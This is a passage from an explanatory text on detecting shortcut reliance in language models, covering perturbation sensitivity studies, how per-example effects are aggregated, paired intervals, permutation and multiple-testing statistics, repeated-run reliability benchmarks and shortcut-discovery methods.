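Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tried to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether irrelevant details would affect it. They made 155 sets of four physics problems, with the problems in each set differing in one detail. In one set, the model must find an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the prompt also gives the laboratory's floor area. Algebra software confirmed that the changes could not affect the correct answer. This is firmer evidence than a person's or another model's judgement that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

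Qwen2.5-7B answered the energy question correctly for all four floor areas. But between the smallest and largest areas, the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by almost two thirds. The researchers labeled a set "sensitive" if this measure was at least 0.5:

sensitivity = largest value of [log p(correct answer | first version) − log p(correct answer | other version)]

A value of 0.5 means the probability fell by about 39%. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, with only 25 sets shared by both. The "sensitive" label depends on which version comes first, since a rise in probability doesn't count.

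Some of the sensitivity may not come from shortcuts. In one kind of set, the changing detail was the unit of a quantity the model needed, such as 200 W or 0.2 kW. The correct answer stayed the same, but the conversion changed. Qwen was sensitive on all five labeled sets of this kind, perhaps only because it found some conversions harder.

Mishra and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on Qwen's hidden state, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. It predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760 using all four versions of a problem, and a similar classifier reached 0.747 using a single version. A classifier based only on the uncertainty of Qwen's next-token predictions reached 0.727, and the sample was too small to show that the hidden-state classifiers were better.

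It is also uncertain how well the classifier handles new problems. The test sets were not in its training data, but 71% of them shared a group of similar templates with that data. On 15 sets written later, the AUROC was 0.820, mostly because the classifier gave high scores to unit changes as a group. Within each of the two kinds of detail in those sets, the AUROC was only about 0.67 to 0.69. When a whole area of physics, such as thermodynamics, was held out, the AUROC was 0.750, which was not distinguishable from the results with randomly shuffled labels (p = 0.368).

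## How should per-example results be combined?

Mishra and colleagues judged each set of physics problems separately, while Ravuru and Srivastava averaged the effects of their edits over many examples. An average can hide large effects on particular examples, as it did in Wu and Xiao's test with hospital records, but a result for one example may be due to chance.

### What an average hides

Suppose a researcher removes a cue from 100 NLI examples and measures how each edit changes the probability of the label that the model originally chose. The table shows three invented results:

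| Change in probability | Mean effect | Mean size of effect, ignoring sign | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 fall from 0.90 to 0.78 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20 fall from 0.90 to 0.30, 80 stay at 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 50 rise from 0.60 to 0.90, 50 fall from 0.60 to 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 50 |

A label with a probability of 0.30 can't be the model's answer, because the other two labels share 0.70 and at least one of them must have 0.35 or more.

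In the first row, the cue contributes a little to every prediction. In the second, it determines 20 predictions and has no effect on the other 80, but the mean is the same. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed word overlap from 106 pairs, BERT's average drop was 15.0 points. That average could likewise come from a drop of 15 points in every pair or of nearly 100 points in 16 pairs.

In the third row, the mean is zero although half the answers change. This can happen even if the model always uses the cue the same way. If "nobody" makes "contradiction" more likely, removing it lowers the probability of the original answer when that answer was "contradiction" and can raise it when the answer was "entailment". Measuring the probability of "contradiction" in every example, whatever the model answered, would avoid this cancellation.

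The mean effect is useful for comparing how strongly two cues shift a model's probabilities overall. The share of changed answers matters more to someone who sees only the answers, but it depends on the model's initial confidence. If every prediction in the first row had started at 0.55, with only one other plausible label, the same shift of −0.12 would have changed all 100 answers. The share should cover all examples, because counting only correct decisions can exaggerate reliance on a cue, as it did for the text detectors.

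A researcher has to look at the full distribution, for instance in a histogram, to see whether the effects are spread evenly or concentrated in a few examples. The 20 affected examples in the second row might all have long premises, which would suggest that the model follows a different rule for such examples.

A change in accuracy can also hide an edit's effects, because the edit may correct some answers and spoil others. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents a library of 68 small text edits and previews results on ARC science questions. Replacing words with others that people easily confuse with them changed about fifty of each model's answers but left every model's accuracy almost unchanged. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the test always took the option the model ranked highest. But some of the options may have been so close that almost any edit would have reversed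 their order.

### Intervals for paired results

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated the mean. The original and edited versions of an example form a pair, so the researcher should calculate the effect for each pair and base the interval on how much these effects vary. In the second row of the table, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.24. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.024 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.07.

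Treating the two versions as separate groups would waste information. Suppose the original probabilities varied between examples with a standard deviation of 0.25, and each fell by exactly 0.12. Comparing the two groups' means would give a standard error of 0.035, mostly due to differences between examples unrelated to the edit. The paired standard error would be zero because every example changed by the same amount.

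Even a narrow interval describes only the mean. In the third row, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06, so the researcher could be confident that the average effect is small even though half the answers changed.

### Chance in a single result

Suppose a model's output is partly random, and for a given input it answers "contradiction" 80% of the time and "neutral" 20% of the time. Two runs on that input will then disagree 32% of the time, even without an edit.

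Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore compare several responses to the original prompt with the same number of responses to the edited one. They score how similar two responses are in meaning using an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers. They then compare how similar the responses to the original prompt are to each other with how similar they are to the responses to the edited prompt.

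To see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the responses between the two groups and recalculate the difference. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. A low p-value shows that the edit changed the meaning of the responses, but the change might be in the explanation rather than the final answer.

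For short answers, a researcher can apply the same reasoning to counts. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" in 8 of 10 runs before an edit and 3 of 10 after it. If the edit had no effect, randomly dividing these 20 answers into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. With 40 runs of each version and the same proportions, the probability would be below 0.01%.

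Training also involves chance. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI several times with different random seeds. Two such models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points but gave different predictions for about 8% of the examples. Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model rejected an application needs to test only that model, but a claim that BERT relies on a cue in a certain example after training on MNLI requires testing several trained copies.

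### Dependence on the edit

Even if a model's output is deterministic, the result can depend on which edit the researcher chooses. Suppose three ways of removing a cue from one example have effects of −0.60, −0.08 and −0.05. A researcher who tried only the first edit would conclude that the prediction depended on the cue. That edit may have had a larger effect because it removed the cue more completely, or because it produced an awkward sentence.

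Making several edits to each example reveals such differences but doesn't increase the number of examples. Five edits to each of 100 examples give 500 effects, but effects for the same example tend to be similar, so an interval calculated as if all 500 were independent would usually be too narrow. A simple solution is to average the five effects for each example, calculate the interval from the 100 averages, and report how much the effects varied within each example.

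A prediction should not be called sensitive just because one of several edits changes it. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer for an unrelated reason, at least one of ten edits would change it about 40% of the time. Running the same number of placebo edits, which leave the cue in place, would show how many changes to expect from editing alone.

### Testing thousands of examples

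Suppose a researcher tests 5,000 examples, with ten runs before and ten after each edit. At a significance level of 0.05, up to about 250 of the results could be false positives.

The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.00001 for each example. Ten runs of each version can't produce a p-value that small. Even if a model switches from answering "contradiction" every time to never answering it, the p-value is 0.0000108, because 2 of the 184,756 ways of dividing 20 runs into two groups of ten are that extreme. If two examples had this p-value, both would pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.00002. Another solution is to rerun only the examples flagged in the first round, using only the new runs for the final test.

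Zhong and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for MNLI examples on which a large BERT model did worse than a very small one. The large model was 10 points more accurate overall. They pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each five times, then compared how often the two sizes got each example right. To measure the effect of chance, they also compared two mixed groups, each with half of the large models and half of the small ones.

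The large models did worse by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of the examples, compared with only 0.35% in the mixed-group baseline. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the large models really were worse on at least about 4% of the examples, although some of these had doubtful or wrong labels. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could establish this for only 1.9%.

Estimating how many examples are affected is easier than identifying them. About one in twelve of the gaps of at least 40 points could be due to chance. Gaps of at least 90 points occurred on 0.91% of the examples and were very unlikely to be due to chance, so a researcher could study those examples individually.

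### Repeated runs and variants of a question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated runs with several versions of each question. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The correct answer may differ between variants.

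The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The main reliability score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, which takes 16 correct answers. For these five models, the score ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but four runs drawn from those six will all be correct only a third of the time. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The real average was much higher because the errors were concentrated in certain questions. The distribution of errors can therefore make models with the same single-try accuracy differ greatly in reliability.

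Failure on one question was only weakly related to failure on its variants. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four questions, it usually answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A model's result on one question may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do on even a very similar one.

Inconsistency alone does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a model's answer can change between runs of the same question even though every cue in the input is the same. On average, about half of the shortfall in the reliability score came from questions that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others, and the rest came from questions it got wrong every time.

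A language model classified the errors and attributed 73% of them to misperceiving an image. It attributed only 8% to answering a familiar version of the question and overlooking a changed detail, which looks more like a shortcut. Consistent answers across runs are not evidence against a shortcut, because a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "nobody" will do so in every run.

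Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly, so the 86% also doesn't estimate reliability on everyday questions. Their results are more useful for finding errors to investigate. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. Something about that variant misled most of the models, and further edits could help identify it.

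### From single explanations to general rules

If the same word keeps appearing in explanations of single predictions, the model may be following a general rule. But a sentiment classifier should use words such as "terrible", so frequency alone doesn't reveal a shortcut. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) look for shortcuts by first averaging the attention that BERT gives each word over a whole dataset. They then look for words that are important in one dataset but not in another, and check whether replacing those words with synonyms changes the model's accuracy.

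Human annotators judged 1 of the top 50 words for a set of film reviews to be a shortcut after the first step, 2 after the second and 16 after the third. They judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences, which doesn't show whether the model relied on it. Some of their judgements are also debatable. For example, they counted "recycled" as a shortcut, although a critic who calls a plot recycled is criticising it. The third step can miss a word if replacing it corrects as many predictions as it spoils.

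In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) look for shortcuts based on combinations of words as well as single words. They mask the words of an input one at a time, starting with the least important according to integrated gradients, until the prediction changes. The words still unmasked just before the change form a candidate rule. They then test the rule on a different dataset, where a shortcut should work less well.

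For a RoBERTa model and examples from MNLI, the method found the rule that "not" in the hypothesis means contradiction. When the model answered "contradiction" for MNLI examples with "not", it was right 94.5% of the time. In ANLI, a harder NLI dataset, it gave that answer for 55.0% of the examples with "not", and its F1 on those examples was 55.6 points lower than on ANLI as a whole. These results are a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but they don't show that "not" caused the errors, since those examples may be harder in other ways. The method also found a rule linking "soon" to neutral, which the researchers had not seen reported before.

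Neither method can describe a relation between two sentences, such as replacing a word with its opposite. To find such relations, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, fit the dataset with a grammar that matches words and phrases in the premise with those in the hypothesis. They rank the matched fragments by mutual information with the label, which averages PMI over all labels and over examples with and without the fragment.

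In SNLI, pairs that changed a verb to a contrasting one, such as "standing" to "sitting", were contradictions 92.6% of the time. On new pairs with this pattern, BERT got 99.4% of the contradictions right but only 55.6% of the exceptions. There were probably only about a dozen exceptions, judging by their frequency in the training data, so the 55.6% figure is very uncertain.

Friedman and colleagues therefore created exceptions to a similar pattern in adjectives. In one example, the premise describes two black dogs splashing on a beach, and the edited hypothesis says the dogs are playing with a white ball. The colours describe different things, so the correct label is neutral. BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for at least one edit in 71.1% of 281 sets. Some sets contained several edits, so the error rate for a single edit may be lower.

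A general rule can also help users find individual examples. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool that searches a dataset for patterns of one or two words or parts of speech that often occur with one label, and lets users read the examples that match each pattern. In a Chinese dataset about spatial reasoning, the tool found 232 such patterns, covering 308 examples. Without these examples, the average accuracy of nine models fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. The models were more accurate on the matching examples, but they may not have used the patterns to solve them.

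One user read the test sentences matching a pattern with "two" and "in" and found that they all had the same wording around those words, which the counts had not shown. The sentences were near copies, apparently because the dataset's makers had altered one original sentence many times. The user decided to balance the labels among such copies in the next version of the dataset.
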